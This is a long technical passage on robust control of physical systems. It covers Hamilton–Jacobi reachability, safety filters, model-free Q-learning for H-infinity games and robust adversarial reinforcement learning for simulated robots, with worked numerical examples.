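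The simpler linear feedback u = −x achieves the attenuation level only for |x| up to about 0.71γ. Van der Schaft conjectured that the nonlinear feedback generally achieves it over a larger region.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

Even when the value is finite everywhere, it may have kinks. Suppose a person walks at speed 1 in a corridor that runs from x = −1 to x = 1, with an exit at each end. The shortest time needed to get out from position x is V(x) = 1 − |x|. The equation for V is |dV/dx| = 1, with V = 0 at the exits. At x = 0, where both exits are equally near, V has a kink, so dV/dx doesn't exist and the equation has no meaning there.

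Ignoring the kink leaves infinitely many solutions, because any zigzag line with slopes of 1 and −1 that is zero at both exits also satisfies the equation everywhere except at its corners.

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions solved this problem in the early 1980s by introducing viscosity solutions. At a kink, where V has no defined slope, they test the slopes of smooth curves that touch V at that point. In the corridor, a curve that touches V from above must have a slope of at most 1 in size, and one that touches from below must have a slope of at least 1 in size. Curves can touch the peak of 1 − |x| only from above, and their slopes there lie between −1 and 1, so the peak passes. A zigzag fails because a flat curve, with slope 0, can touch the bottom of a valley from below. It makes sense to rule out such a valley, because its bottom would have a quicker way out than the points on either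 side, even though there is no exit there. The name comes from fluid mechanics, where viscosity smooths a flow. Adding a little smoothing to the equation rounds off the kinks in the same way, and the rounded solutions approach the right one as the smoothing shrinks to zero.

Viscosity solutions also reconciled the different definitions of a differential game's value. Bernhard states the theorem for games of finite duration. Under Isaacs's condition and some regularity assumptions, the value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of Isaacs's equation, and all the other definitions agree with it.

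### From total cost to the worst moment

The H-infinity cost adds up deviations over time. For a drone near a wall or two aircraft on crossing paths, the worst single moment matters more. Let m(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, that is positive in allowed states and negative in failed ones. The controller tries to maximize the smallest margin along the trajectory, and the adversary tries to minimize it. If the value V(x) of this game is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure from x whatever the adversary does, and if V(x) is negative, the adversary can force a failure. Isaacs called a contest over which side wins a game of kind, and the surface where V = 0 is his barrier.

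Control engineers call the calculation reachability analysis. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that V is the viscosity solution of

∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)} = 0,

where V equals m at the final time. Without the "min with 0", the equation would record only the margin at the final moment, and a controller could seem to avoid a wall by passing through it and out the other side. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary freeze the state at any time, and the extra term expresses that power. V can therefore only fall as the time remaining grows.

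They also let the adversary see the controller's current input, but not its future ones. If this changes the computed unsafe set, it can only enlarge it, which is the safer error. The adversary may also change the disturbance abruptly at any moment, so the result can be too pessimistic if the real uncertainty is a fixed quantity, such as an unknown mass.

The one-state plant x' = x + u + w shows how the analysis works. Suppose the control u satisfies |u| ≤ 2, the disturbance w satisfies |w| ≤ 0.5, and the system fails if |x| exceeds 3. At a positive x, the controller's best choice is u = −2 and the adversary's is w = 0.5, so x' = x − 1.5. The controller can stop the state from growing as long as x is at most 1.5. By symmetry, the robustly safe set is |x| ≤ 1.5. Without a disturbance it would be |x| ≤ 2.

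From a start x(0) above 1.5, the adversary can drive the state along

x(t) = 1.5 + (x(0) − 1.5)eᵗ,

which crosses any limit eventually. Starting from 1.6, it reaches 3 after 2.7 time units. If the game lasts only one time unit, every start up to 2.05 is still safe, and if it lasts three, every start up to 1.57. The set of doomed states grows backwards from the failure limit towards 1.5 as the horizon lengthens.

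This plant has no finite H-infinity level against all disturbances because its actuator has limits. Reachability can handle those limits because it also limits the size of the disturbance. However, it does not measure how well the controller performs inside the safe set, so a state that swings between −1.5 and 1.5 forever counts as safe.

### Safety filters

A safety filter uses the safe set to supervise another controller, such as a neural network that nobody can check by inspection. For the one-state plant, the filter lets that controller do anything while |x| is below 1.5. At x = 1.5, the filter overrides it with u = −2, the only input that keeps the state in the safe set if the adversary pushes at full strength.

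A digital filter has to act slightly earlier, because it cannot intervene between time steps. Suppose the time step is 0.1, x = 1.4, and the main controller proposes u = 0. The worst next state is 1.60, outside the safe set, so the filter rejects the proposal. At x = 1.3, the worst next state would be 1.49, so the filter would accept the same proposal.

Filters differ in what they do after rejecting an input. A switching filter switches to the safest known policy, which here means u = −2. A less abrupt filter makes the smallest change to the input that keeps the next state safe, which at x = 1.4 means u = −0.95. A control barrier function makes the change more gradual still by limiting how fast the distance to the edge may shrink. If this distance may shrink by at most a fifth per step, the filter starts to reject u = 0 at about x = 0.81, and at x = 1 it requires an input of −0.55 or lower.

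All these filters look one step ahead, and one that keeps the system safe may still stop it from reaching its goal. A robot can halt in front of an obstacle because the task controller pushes forward and the filter pushes back equally hard. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) returns to the H-infinity game to address this. It includes the filter's push in the plant for which the long-run controller is optimized, and adds a sideways push when the filter and the controller oppose each other. The game treats the sideways push as a disturbance, so the controller has to tolerate it. In the paper's simulations, the system got stuck less often.

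### Why grids run out of room

Computing V for a general plant usually means storing it on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as in dynamic programming. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions, while four or five were slow but feasible.

Faster hardware has increased the speed of these computations far more than the number of dimensions they can handle. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard three-dimensional pursuit game in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-dimensional game on a grid with 31 points per variable, about a million in all, takes 16 milliseconds. A robot can therefore recompute its safe set at every control step when the wind or the obstacles change, instead of relying on one computed before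 the mission.

Each further state variable multiplies the number of points by 31, and a walking robot can have 36 state variables. At the same speed per point, a system with six would take about 15 seconds and one with twelve would take more than 400 years.

Even in low dimensions, a grid gives an approximation, not a strict proof. Mitchell and colleagues noted that some rival methods guarantee that any error is on the safe side, while numerical solutions of their own equation did not. Weekly and Bayen checked their solver against established software, and for the pursuit game its unsafe set matched the reference to within 0.04% of the number of grid cells.

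Other methods avoid the grid by computing V at one state at a time. Weekly and Bayen describe recent versions that treat a nonlinear plant as linear, bound the resulting error, and let the adversary choose the error within that bound. These versions can give guarantees in high dimensions, but the safe sets they produce are smaller than necessary.

### Learning the value instead

A neural network can represent V without a grid. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, however, and a safety value depends on the worst moment. In discrete time it satisfies

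V(x) = min{m(x), max over u, min over w of V(next state)}.

This equation has too many solutions. Any constant below the smallest possible margin satisfies it, so a learning algorithm could settle on a useless answer. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version for a controller without an adversary:

V(x) = (1 − λ)m(x) + λ·min{m(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

Discounting by λ acts as if the game ended at each step with probability 1 − λ. The equation then has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess because each update multiplies the largest error by at most λ. This result assumes exact updates at every state, so it doesn't cover a trained network. Discounting also gives distant failures less weight, so some states from which failure is inevitable can look safe.

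Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac added the adversary in 2023 with ISAACS, short for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety. One network estimates the safety value, a second chooses the control to raise that value, and a third chooses the disturbance to lower it. Training does not prove that the third network has found the worst disturbance, so the learned value does not guarantee safety by itself, and a filter needs a separate check. One such check runs the fallback policy ahead in a fast simulator before the robot acts. It covers only the disturbances included in the simulation and depends on the simulator being right.

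#### A barrier from a learned value

A filter that uses V must also predict the next state, which normally requires a model of the plant. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a function Q(x, u, w), the safety value after both players have chosen their moves. The filter then considers only inputs that keep Q above a set fraction of V under the worst w, and picks the one closest to the task controller's proposal.

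Oh and colleagues prove that with the exact V and Q, this filter protects every state in the largest possible robustly safe set and always leaves at least one permitted input, but the networks only approximate these functions. Searching for the worst w at every step would take too long, so another network supplies it. They train that network against many different controllers, because a disturbance that is effective against the trained fallback policy may be harmless against the filter's inputs. For the learned version, they prove only that if the network's disturbance is worse than all similar ones, the filter also withstands those similar ones, so a very different disturbance could still make the filter fail.

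Their first test is an inverted pendulum that fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees. With only two state variables, the correct safe set can be computed on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. Oh and colleagues started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's safe set, against the worst disturbance they could compute for that filter. The learned filter stayed safe in every run. A filter based on a heuristic barrier also stayed safe in every run, even though they knew the barrier was invalid under the pendulum's control limits, so passing 20 runs is weak evidence of a guarantee.

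The second test uses a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary can push its torso at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and the robot fails if a corner of the torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% with no filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the new filter. The switching filter intervened at the last moment, when a small error in the learned value could make the robot fail, and its rapid switching often kept the robot from moving forward.

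A filter that fails in 5% of trials would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of passing all 50. The test adversary was also the network that the new filter uses to predict the worst disturbance, which may have favoured the new filter over the switching filter.

#### Disturbances inside a world model

Some disturbances are hard to write down. A robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate may have only camera images to work from, with no measurement of how slippery the spatula is. It can use a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next in a compressed, or latent, description of the images. The numbers in that description have no clear physical meaning, so a designer can't limit the disturbance in physical units, such as to 50 newtons.

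Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead let the adversary alter the model's predictions. Their method, LUCID, requires the altered prediction to stay close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The altered prediction must also resemble situations in the training data, since otherwise the adversary could win by inventing impossible events.

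Seo and Bajcsy set both limits with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. For each recording, they find the largest difference between what the model predicted and what happened. They choose a limit that 99% of the recordings stay within. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recordings, there is at least a 99% chance that all its transitions stay within the limit.

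The first test of LUCID used a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle using only images. The problem is small enough to compute the true safe set on a grid. One kind of disturbance randomly reverses the car's steering, and the other makes the car drift.

| | Steering reversals | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states that the ordinary filter judged safe | 13.0% | 33.7% |
| Unsafe states that LUCID judged safe | 4.6% | 6.6% |
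| Failures with the ordinary filter | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Failures with LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% |

The ordinary filter uses the same world model without an adversary. The adversarial filter was very sensitive to the adversary's limits. In the drift test, halving the divergence limit made it miss 27% of unsafe states, while doubling the limit made it reject 73% of safe ones. Removing the requirement to resemble the training data raised the share of rejected safe states to 76%.

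In a simulated task in which a robot arm tilts one block to slide another onto a third, LUCID reduced one policy's failures from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. The same policy never completed the task with a filter whose adversary could produce impossible events. On the real egg-serving robot, LUCID's filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. In another experiment, with 20 trials per method, the robot used LUCID's pessimistic predictions to choose among eight candidate movements, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

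The statistical guarantee covers the limits on the adversary, not the safety of the robot. It holds on average over many runs, so it may fail in particular situations. Seo and Bajcsy warn that it may weaken further as the adversary steers the model's predictions away from the recorded conditions. Because training enforces the limits only through penalties, the adversary can sometimes exceed them. Training may also miss the worst disturbance within the limits. The adversary also cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent.

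## Can the game be solved without a model?

The game can be solved without a model if the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. The Riccati equation contains the matrices A, B and D, but a learner can reach the same solution from records of the state, control and disturbance. Control engineers call this approach adaptive dynamic programming. It repeats the backward steps of dynamic programming, with measured transitions in place of the model.

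### Q-learning for two players

In a doctoral thesis, Asma Al-Tamimi (2007) developed four such algorithms for discrete-time problems, including one that needs no plant model. The same year, Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf published a model-free algorithm of this kind for the H-infinity game, a form of Q-learning. It estimates a function Q(x, u, w), the cost if the players choose u and w in state x and follow their best strategies afterwards.

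Suppose the current estimate of the value is px². For a plant with one state and the usual cost,

Q(x, u, w) = x² + u² − γ²w² + p(next state)².

The next state of a linear plant is a weighted sum of x, u and w, so Q is quadratic in these three variables:

Q = Hxx x² + Huu u² + Hww w² + 2Hxu xu + 2Hxw xw + 2Huw uw.

The six coefficients are unknown, but the learner has measured the next state, so it can compute the right side of the first equation for every recorded transition. It can then find the coefficients by least squares.

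Take the earlier plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) at γ = 2. The estimate starts at p = 0, and the first round raises it to p = 1. In the second round, six transitions are enough:

| x | u | w | Next state | Q computed from the data | Coefficient it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Hxx = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Huu = 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Hww = −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Hxu = 1 |
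| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Hxw = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Huw = 1 |

At the saddle point, neither player can gain by a small change in its own move, so

Hxu x + Huu u + Huw w = 0

Hxw x + Huw u + Hww w = 0.

The solution is u = −0.571x and w = 0.143x. Substituting these moves into Q gives the new estimate, p = 1.571. Further rounds give 1.72, 1.75 and finally 1.76, the same numbers as the model-based recursion. In larger plants, the coefficients become blocks of a matrix H, and the same two equations give both players' gain matrices.

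The fitted coefficients also show when γ is too low, because Hww then stops being negative. At γ² = 1.5, this happens in the third round, when Hww = 0.25.

### How much data does it take?

If the state, control and disturbance have N components in total, H has N(N + 1)/2 unknown entries. Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf tested their method on an F-16 autopilot with three state variables, one control input and one disturbance, a gust of wind. With N = 5, H had 15 unknown entries. The learned gains converged to the Riccati solution. A linear model of a robot with 36 state variables, 12 motors and a three-component push would have 1,326 unknowns.

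Solving for many unknowns at every step can be slow. *Data-Driven H-infinity Control with a Real-Time and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Aalipour and Khani, 2023) reduces the computation from the cube of the number of unknowns to its square. For the robot, that is a reduction from about 2.3 billion operations to 1.8 million, up to a constant factor.

Learning a model first can take less data. The aircraft's matrices A, B and D have 15 entries, and each transition gives three equations, one per state variable. Five noise-free transitions therefore identify the model, and the Riccati equation then gives the controller. Q-learning also has 15 unknowns but gets only one equation from each transition, so it needs 15 transitions. The case for skipping the model is stronger when no Riccati equation applies. Hu and colleagues give as examples controllers with a restricted structure,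 such as several local controllers that each receive part of the state, and neural-network policies that act on camera images.

### What must the data contain?

#### Enough variety

If both players follow their current strategies exactly, u = −kx and w = lx, every product in the quadratic formula is a multiple of x². Even a million transitions then provide only one distinct equation for six unknowns. *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (2024) encounters the same difficulty in a related game, where the least-squares problem is ill-posed without modification.

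The usual remedy is to add random probing signals to both inputs, which need not distort the answer. *Minimax Q-learning design for H control of linear discrete-time systems* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2022) reports no bias from such signals in its method, which it applies to a power generator with a varying load. This is because the regression uses the moves the players actually made, including the random part (see the table above), so it fits the right function whatever those moves were.

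#### No unrecorded noise

Noise that the learner does not record is more harmful. Suppose random shocks with variance 0.25 also hit the one-state plant. At p = 1, they raise the average of every computed Q in the table by 0.25. The least-squares fit then gives u = −0.456x instead of −0.571x. More data doesn't remove this error, but adding a constant term to the formula for Q does, because the constant absorbs the extra 0.25.

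*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for H2/H∞ Control of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2023) extends Q-learning to plants with random terms in their dynamics. The two players have different cost functions, so the algorithm estimates one matrix for each player. The test again uses an F-16 model, with γ = 1 and 20 samples per iteration.

All these regressions also need a record of the disturbance w. This is easy to get in a simulator, where the programmer generates w, but an aircraft needs a sensor to measure the gusts.

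### When nature chooses the disturbance

A second line of work covers continuous time and nonlinear plants, where the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation replaces the Riccati equation. Most of it builds on policy iteration, which evaluates the current pair of strategies, uses the result to improve them, and repeats. The standard version has two nested loops, so the disturbance strategy has to converge before each controller update.

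In *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (Vamvoudakis, 2011), a thesis supervised by Frank Lewis, both loops run at once, a method Vamvoudakis calls synchronous policy iteration. Three neural networks represent the value, the control and the disturbance, and all three adjust continuously while the plant runs. Vamvoudakis proves that with large enough networks and persistent probing, the state and the errors in the network weights eventually stay within fixed bounds. The method avoids solving the partial differential equation directly, but it still requires a full model of the plant.

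Luo, Wu and Huang (2013), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*, raised a practical objection to methods like this. These methods are on-policy, meaning that they evaluate a pair of strategies with data that those strategies generate. During learning, the disturbance would have to follow the learner's current formula for it, which is impossible when the disturbance is something like wind that nobody can control.

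Their off-policy method accepts data from any control and disturbance signals and corrects for the difference. For the continuous one-state plant x' = x + u + w at γ = 2, let the strategies under evaluation be u₀ = −p₀x and w₀ = p₀x/4. The new estimate p then satisfies, over any time interval from t to t + h,

p{x(t)² − x(t+h)² + 2∫x[(u − u₀) + (w − w₀)] dτ} = ∫(x² + u₀² − 4w₀²) dτ.

Here u and w are the signals that actually occurred. Everything except p is measured or known, and the plant's growth rate does not appear. The learner can reuse the same recording in every round, because only u₀ and w₀ change. The method is only partly model-free, because the learner still needs to know how strongly u and w act on the state.

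Luo and colleagues tested it on a continuous-time F-16 model at γ = 5. Because they knew how the inputs affect the system, they had to learn only the six entries of P. With 100 samples, each covering 0.1 seconds of random inputs, the estimates matched the Riccati solution after five rounds. Lengthening the intervals to as much as 0.5 seconds made no difference.

*H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* does the same for linear discrete-time plants, without a model or any control over the disturbance.

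#### The starting point

Luo and colleagues show that their updates are equivalent to Newton's method for solving equations, which converges fast from a good starting point and can fail from a bad one. For the one-state plant, starting at p = 2 gives 4, 3.25 and then 3.10, which is correct to two decimals. Starting at p = 1.2 gives −10.4 and eventually −0.43, the wrong solution of the Riccati equation. The feedback u = −1.2x stabilizes this plant when there is no disturbance, but the starting value must exceed 4/3 for the state to decay even when the adversary plays its matching strategy.

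The F-16 model is stable without control, so its learner could start from zero. For other plants, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a starting point is a matter of experience. *Policy Iteration Q-Learning for Data-Based Two-Player Zero-Sum Game* (2021) bases its convergence proof on Kantorovich's theorem, which gives conditions on the starting point under which Newton's method succeeds. The Q-learning example above avoids the problem by working forward from p = 0, but it converges more slowly near the solution.

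#### The right class of functions

A quadratic value function is exact only for a linear plant. If the actuator can saturate but the recorded motions are all too small to saturate it, a quadratic fits the data perfectly, and the fit doesn't reveal the saturation.

For nonlinear plants, the designer must choose the terms of the value function. For a standard test problem in which a rotating weight damps the motion of a cart on a spring, Luo and colleagues chose all 10 quadratic terms in the four state variables and 10 of the 35 possible fourth-order terms. The coefficients of these terms converged in three rounds, using 300 samples. In a simulation with one decaying random disturbance, the ratio of output size to disturbance size settled at 3.70, below the required level of 6. But a simulation with one disturbance cannot confirm a worst-case bound, and the proof of convergence assumes that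 the number of terms can grow without limit.

*A Q‐Learning Algorithm to Solve the Two‐Player Zero‐Sum Game Problem* also does not assume that the designer knows how the inputs act on a nonlinear plant. The algorithm uses one neural network instead of three, but it still requires persistent probing, and its solution is only local and approximate.

### Policy gradients that keep the bound

In policy-gradient training, each new controller runs on the plant, so it matters whether the intermediate controllers are safe as well as the final one.

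In LQR, any sufficiently small step that lowers the cost keeps the loop stable. For the continuous one-state plant, this is because the average cost, (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)), goes to infinity as k falls to 1, where the loop becomes unstable.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, minimize an upper bound on the average cost while requiring the controller to achieve a level γ. For the one-state plant, this bound is p(k), the largest J that the adversary can force from x(0) = 1. At γ = 2, the permitted gains are those above 2.22. p(k) is only 4.86 at this edge but 5.11 at k = 8, well inside the permitted range, so a falling cost no longer shows that the controller is staying away from the edge.

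Two of the three update rules that Zhang and colleagues examined nevertheless keep the bound without any explicit safeguard. They call this implicit regularization. For the one-state plant, both rules reduce to

k′ = k − 2η(k − p),

where p is p(k) and η is the step size. With η no greater than ½, the new gain k′ lies between k and p.

The test from the bounded real lemma shows why this is safe. A gain k achieves the level γ if some positive p makes 1 + k² − 2(k − 1)p + p²/γ² zero or negative. For the old gain, this expression is zero. Replacing k by k′ while keeping the old p changes it by

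(k′ − p)² − (k − p)²,

which cannot be positive, because k′ is at least as close to p as k was. The old p therefore certifies the new controller. Starting from k = 2.3, close to the edge, steps with η = ½ give gains of 3.83, 3.23 and 3.10.

In larger plants, the choice of update matters. The two safe rules, the natural policy gradient and the Gauss–Newton method, shrink the matrix K − BᵀP evenly in all directions of the state space when the control weights are as above. The ordinary gradient multiplies this matrix by another that gives more weight to the directions in which the state is usually large. A step can then lower the total cost while making the controller worse in some direction, and the old P may no longer certify the new controller. Zhang and colleagues also prove that both safe rules reach the best controller from any permitted start, even though the problem is not convex.

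#### From exact gradients to samples

These proofs assume a known model. Without one, the learner has to estimate the slopes of the cost by running the plant with slightly different gains and comparing the results. These estimates contain errors, so a controller that is barely inside the permitted set is not safe enough.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, solved this problem for games with a finite horizon. They could not sample the safe update directly, because it depends on how the state moves under a worst-case disturbance that the learner does not know. They therefore returned to the game and trained an adversary to supply that disturbance. The adversary learns a nearly optimal reply to each controller before the controller takes one step, because simpler alternating updates can become unstable.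 They proved that every controller stays far enough inside the permitted set to absorb the sampling errors, and that a finite number of samples suffices.

In 2023, Jiduan Wu and colleagues simplified the method and proved that the number of samples required grows only about as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

The method must start with a controller that already achieves γ. On a finite horizon, any linear controller does so if γ is large enough, but a small γ requires a better one. The practical objection of Luo and colleagues also applies, because the adversary has to apply its disturbances during training, which requires a simulator or a test rig.

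### The game inside μ-synthesis

A solver for the H-infinity game can also serve as one step of a larger design method, such as μ-synthesis, which is named after a measure of robustness to structured errors. μ-synthesis uses the known structure of the model errors to avoid the overly cautious designs that result from using the small-gain theorem.

Consider a loop with two channels and the constant gain matrix

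| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

Its largest gain is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. But if two errors δ₁ and δ₂ act on separate channels, the loop fails only when δ₁δ₂ = 1, which requires at least one of them to have size 1 or more. Measuring the first channel's signals in units ten times as large turns both nonzero entries into 1 and leaves δ₁ and δ₂ unchanged. The small-gain theorem then gives the correct tolerance of 1.

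The usual design procedure, DK-iteration, alternates between two steps. It first solves an H-infinity problem for the controller K with the units fixed. It then fixes K and looks for the units, collected in a matrix D, that give the smallest worst-case gain.

In 2021, Darioush Keivan and colleagues developed a model-free version of DK-iteration for controllers that measure the full state. In the first step, a learned controller plays the game against a learned adversary. In the second, the algorithm changes the units slightly and measures how the estimated gain changes. Even with an exact model, DK-iteration may not find the best design, because choosing K and D together is not a convex problem. The learned version has the same weakness and adds estimation error in both steps.

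## How did deep reinforcement learning take over the disturbance player?

Robots that walk or fly have no Riccati equation for a learner to recover, so researchers kept the game against the worst disturbance but trained the disturbance player as a second learning agent. The first version stayed close to the game in H-infinity control, and later versions changed its rules.

### An actor, a disturber and a critic

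In 2000, Morimoto and Doya turned Isaacs's equation into a learning problem (a journal version followed in 2005). They took an ordinary reward r and added a term for the disturbance:

q = r(x, u) + γ²|w|².

The controller tries to maximize the total of q and the adversary tries to minimize it, so the added term is the usual penalty on the adversary, with its sign reversed because rewards have replaced costs. The total also discounts future rewards, so that a reward s time units away counts e^(−s/τ) times as much as one now.

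Their model-free method has three learners. The critic estimates V(x), the discounted total of q from state x onwards. The actor chooses u and the disturber chooses w, each adding a little random noise to its choice. At every moment the critic computes

δ = q − V/τ + dV/dt,

which is positive when events turn out better for the controller than V predicted. The actor then shifts its policy towards the noise it has just added, and the disturber shifts away from its own. When δ is negative, both do the opposite.

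Morimoto and Doya first tested this on balancing a pendulum upright, with linearized dynamics and γ = 2, so that they could compare the results with the correct solution from the Riccati equation. The actor's and disturber's gains came close to the Riccati gains. A second version used a model of how the inputs affect the pendulum and computed both players' moves from the slope of V. Its learned matrix P converged to the Riccati solution. Learning started from a controller that already stabilized the pendulum.

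The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below, which is nonlinear. The reward was cos θ − 1 − 0.04u², where θ is the angle from upright and u is the controller's torque. With γ set to 0.22, the adversary's penalty was 0.048 per unit of squared disturbance, slightly more than the controller's penalty of 0.04 per unit of squared torque. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and a standard one on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard controller failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. One altered pendulum is thin evidence for robustness in general, but nobody had programmed these changes in mass and friction into training.

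### A biped that keeps walking

Two years later, in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, Morimoto and Atkeson applied the game with a penalized disturbance to a simulated two-legged robot that was 0.4 metres tall and had five links and ten state variables. They used a model of the robot to improve a single walking trajectory, approximating the value near it by a quadratic function at each time step instead of storing the value on a grid. The adversary could apply torques at the ankle and the other joints, subject to a quadratic penalty.

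Morimoto and Atkeson then added friction at the hips and knees that the model left out. Every controller coped with the lower level of friction. At three times that level, the walker fell after 49 steps with a hand-tuned controller and after 24 with one optimized in the same way as the minimax controller but without an adversary. With the minimax controller, it was still walking at 1,000 steps, when they stopped the trial. Without the extra friction, the minimax controller used 9% more control effort than the one optimized without an adversary.

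Designing the controller against an adversary kept the robot upright despite friction that its model had not accounted for. The robot could then collect data on that friction, and a controller redesigned with the corrected model used a third less effort.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues brought the disturbance player into deep reinforcement learning in 2017 with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They described it as Morimoto and Doya's approach extended to neural networks, but they dropped that approach's penalty on the size of the disturbance. In RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and the only limit on the adversary is a cap on its force.

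Robust adversarial reinforcement learning started from the difficulty of training agents for bad conditions. A designer could list every property, such as mass or friction, that might differ between the simulator and the world, and train on the combinations where the agent does worst. But the list would never be complete, and sampling disturbances at random wastes effort because most are harmless. A learned adversary searches for the harmful ones. It has to keep learning as the agent trains, because the agent can adapt to the particular behavior of a fixed opponent.

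Training alternates between the two players:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed. The two players act together in the simulator for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm updates the agent to raise its reward. It repeats this step a set number of times.
3. The agent's policy stays fixed, and the algorithm updates the adversary in the same way to lower that reward.
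4. The algorithm returns to step 2.

Within each phase, the fixed player is part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method can update the other player. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a policy changes in one update. Each player was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same alternation for small unmanned aircraft, but with a different update method.

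The adversary can have different abilities from the agent. Pinto and colleagues compare giving both the same abilities to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, and prefer to let the adversary push wherever the designer suspects a weakness. In a simulator, it could also change the friction or mass during an episode. In their experiments, it applied forces at fixed points on five standard simulated machines.

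| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best policy without adversary | Best policy with RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
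| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The rewards in the table come from tests without any disturbance. RARL's best policy is 7% ahead on HalfCheetah and 8% ahead on Walker2D, and about 1% behind on Swimmer and Hopper. These figures are for the best of 50 policies that Pinto and colleagues trained for each task from different random starts. RARL's average over all 50 was higher on every task except the pendulum, which was easy for both methods. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from run to run. Much of the benefit was therefore that training succeeded more often, which is different from tolerating disturbances.

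Three further tests measured robustness. In the first, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's agents did better, as expected, because they had practised against similar opponents. The second test changed the torso's mass (the pole's mass, for the pendulum), and the third changed the friction with the ground. These two tests are more informative because the adversaries in training never altered mass or friction. RARL's agents kept more of their reward as either quantity moved away from its training value, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they also did so for most combinations of the two changes.

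The comparison was only with agents trained without disturbances, so it does not show whether a learned adversary helps more than random pushes would.

The adversary's behaviour suggests that it learned to push in ways that random disturbances rarely would. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and risked running off the track. A push the other way would have been less harmful, because the cart could have slowed down in response. Against Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air and lifted the foot when it touched the ground, which reduced its grip.

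### What changed in the game

RARL's game differs from Başar and Bernhard's in three of its rules. Each difference removes something that the H-infinity guarantee relied on.

#### The price became a limit

Lee and Lee point out that without a penalty or a limit on its disturbance, the adversary keeps enlarging it, and the two learners never settle on useful policies. Either a penalty or a limit prevents this, but they lead to different attacks.

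An adversary penalized by γ² times the energy of its push will push only when the damage exceeds the penalty. Suppose a push of energy 4 makes a robot fall and lose 100 units of reward. At γ² = 20 the penalty is 80, so the adversary pushes. At γ² = 30 the penalty is 120, so it doesn't. An adversary with only a force limit always gains from the push if the limit allows it.

The two adversaries also differ near rest. For the one-state plant x' = x + u + w at γ = 2, the adversary penalised for its disturbance plays w = 0.77x, which is zero when x = 0. An adversary that can apply any force up to 1 without penalty would push at full strength even from rest, so RARL's agents train under constant disturbance.

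The penalty on disturbances also let the H-infinity bound cover disturbances of every size. A saddle point of RARL's game would guarantee a certain reward against every push within a set limit, but not against a push 10% over it. The designer has to choose that limit separately for each machine. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from earlier work in which the limit is 0.005 for a pole on a cart and 1.0 for each of three legged robots.

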